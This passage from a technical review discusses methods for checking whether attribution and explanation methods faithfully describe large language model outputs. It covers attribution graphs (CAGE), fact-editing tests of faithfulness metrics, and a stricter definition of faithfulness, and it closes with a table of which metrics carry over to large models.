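Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover such effects with a method called CAGE. It first uses an existing attribution method to score how strongly each prompt sentence and each earlier output sentence affects the next one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each output sentence add up to 1. These numbers form a matrix $A$, and the total influence is

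$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a later sentence cannot influence an earlier one.

The invented numbers below show what this changes for the age example, where the prompt gives the birth year in one sentence and today's date in another.

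| Sentence in the response | Birth year | Today's date | Earlier response sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990." | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| "He is 34 years old.", direct influence | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "He is 34 years old.", total influence | 0.59 | 0.41 | – |

The birth year's total influence on the age is $0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.59$, because 0.60 of the influence comes from the earlier sentence and 90% of that goes back to the birth year. The direct scores include only the 0.05 for the birth year, which makes today's date look seven times as important.

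Walker and Ewetz added this step to five attribution methods and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that required several steps of reasoning or retrieval. Adding the step improved the score in all 80 comparisons in their main deletion tests, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the third.

They also inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematical word problems and measured what percentage of the original sentences received a reasonable share of the credit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the step to a simple removal method raised this percentage from 26% to 44%, but the method still missed more than half of the original sentences. The measure assumes that each original sentence matters about equally to the model, which may be false.

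CAGE describes influence as a flow that only adds up, and Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction of the model's behaviour, not an account of its internal computation. The method sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence that makes an answer less likely disappears. It also needs the intermediate text, so it can't trace reasoning that a service hides from the user.

Walker and Ewetz left surrogate methods such as ContextCite out of the comparison. In principle, a surrogate could supply the numbers in the graph if it also treated earlier output sentences as units. This would take more queries, since each output sentence has a different set of earlier sentences to mask.

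The evaluation needs a similar change. If a removal test keeps the original reasoning in place, an explanation that correctly points to the birth year may score low. Having the model rewrite its reasoning after each removal avoids this, but takes more computation and adds random variation. Scoring the whole response is a partial solution, because the probability of "He was born in 1990" will fall even if the probability of the age does not.

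### Checking metrics against a known reason

To test whether a metric identifies faithful explanations, researchers need cases where they know why a model gave its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing facts stored in a model. They call the test Causal Diagnosticity.

For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital and another treat London as the capital. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good metric should therefore score this explanation above "No, because London is the capital of France". The metric's diagnosticity is again the share of such pairs of explanations that it ranks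 correctly.

Most of the edits are statements in the prompt, though Zaman and Srivastava also tried changing the model's weights. The pairs cover checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions in several steps. The test depends on the edit working as intended, because if the model answered "No" for some unrelated reason, both explanations would be unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the metrics' performance varied across tasks and models. Filler Tokens did best overall. It replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. Metrics that return a continuous score generally did better than yes-or-no metrics but could be sensitive to noise. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded more pessimistically that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline.

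These results concern explanations written in ordinary language, so they do not validate comprehensiveness, $R^2$ or any other metric for surrogate scores. One of the seven metrics, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP scores to compare the input words that influenced an answer with those that influenced the written explanation, but it does not test whether the scores themselves are faithful.

The design could still work for surrogates. If a statement in the prompt changes the model's answer, a good explanation should rank that statement highly, and a good metric should score that explanation well. This test resembles the earlier ones that planted shortcuts in classifiers, but it requires no retraining. Like those shortcuts, a single decisive statement would be an easy case.

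*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) scored LIME and SHAP on five language models, measuring agreement with people, stability, consistency with attention patterns, and how much explanations differ between classes. LIME did well on several of these measures, but none of them tests whether the output depended on the words that LIME ranked highest. The consistency measure also favours attention-based explanations, which came close to a perfect score on it.

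### Interventions the model was trained on

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing a word, within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs that define the scores.

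Surrogate fidelity tests agreement but not validity. A surrogate could have an $R^2$ of 1 on strings absent from the model's training data, and it would then accurately describe how the model handles strange inputs. The paper faults SHAP and occlusion because they commonly create such inputs by replacing tokens with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks.

Guide Labs proposed this definition and also trained its diffusion model, Steerling-8B, on masks to satisfy it. The company therefore stands to benefit from a definition that most competing models fail, though the argument for the second condition does not depend on who makes it.

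The definition's reach depends on what counts as preparation. A strict reading requires training on masks or a similar procedure, which excludes nearly all surrogate explanations of ordinary chat models. A looser reading would accept altered inputs that resemble normal text. An article missing one sentence still resembles other articles more than a paragraph missing half its words resembles other paragraphs, so explanations in terms of whole sentences or documents are more likely to satisfy this reading than explanations in terms of words.

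Meeting the second condition does not make the first easier to meet. Even if a model can handle masks, adding up the effects of single words can give the wrong effect for two words together, as it did with "never" and "fails". To account for this, the definition requires an explanation to specify the interventions it covers. An explanation could then be faithful for removing one sentence at a time but not for removing several.

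### Which metrics carry over

These problems affect some metrics more than others. The table summarises what each metric can measure on a large language model, the controls it needs, and what the studies discussed here have not tested.

| Metric | What carries over | Controls needed | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ and RMSE on new masks | How well a surrogate predicts the chosen output number | A second removal operator; repeated runs if outputs vary | Whether a good fit survives a change of operator |
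| Linear datamodeling score | Whether the scores put altered inputs in the right order | A separate group for answers that no source affects | Whether the ranking of methods survives a change of operator |
| Comprehensiveness and top-$k$ drop | Whether the answer needs the chosen text | Random removals of equal length; a query without context; refusal rates | Surrogates compared under both deletion and infill |
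| Sufficiency and ICE's retention score | Whether the chosen text is enough to restore the output | Random sets; two operators; several cut-offs; a count of ties | Surrogates on large language models in ICE |
| Soft metrics at fixed $\pi$ | A comparison with equal amounts of text, if the word vectors are accessible | A common way to rescale scores and treat zeros | LIME and SHAP |
| Removal tests on long reasoning | Direct influence on a fixed response | New reasoning after each removal | Surrogates within an attribution graph |
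| Planted text with a known effect | Whether a method finds a dominant cause | A check that the model really relies on the planted text | Cases with weak evidence spread over many sentences |
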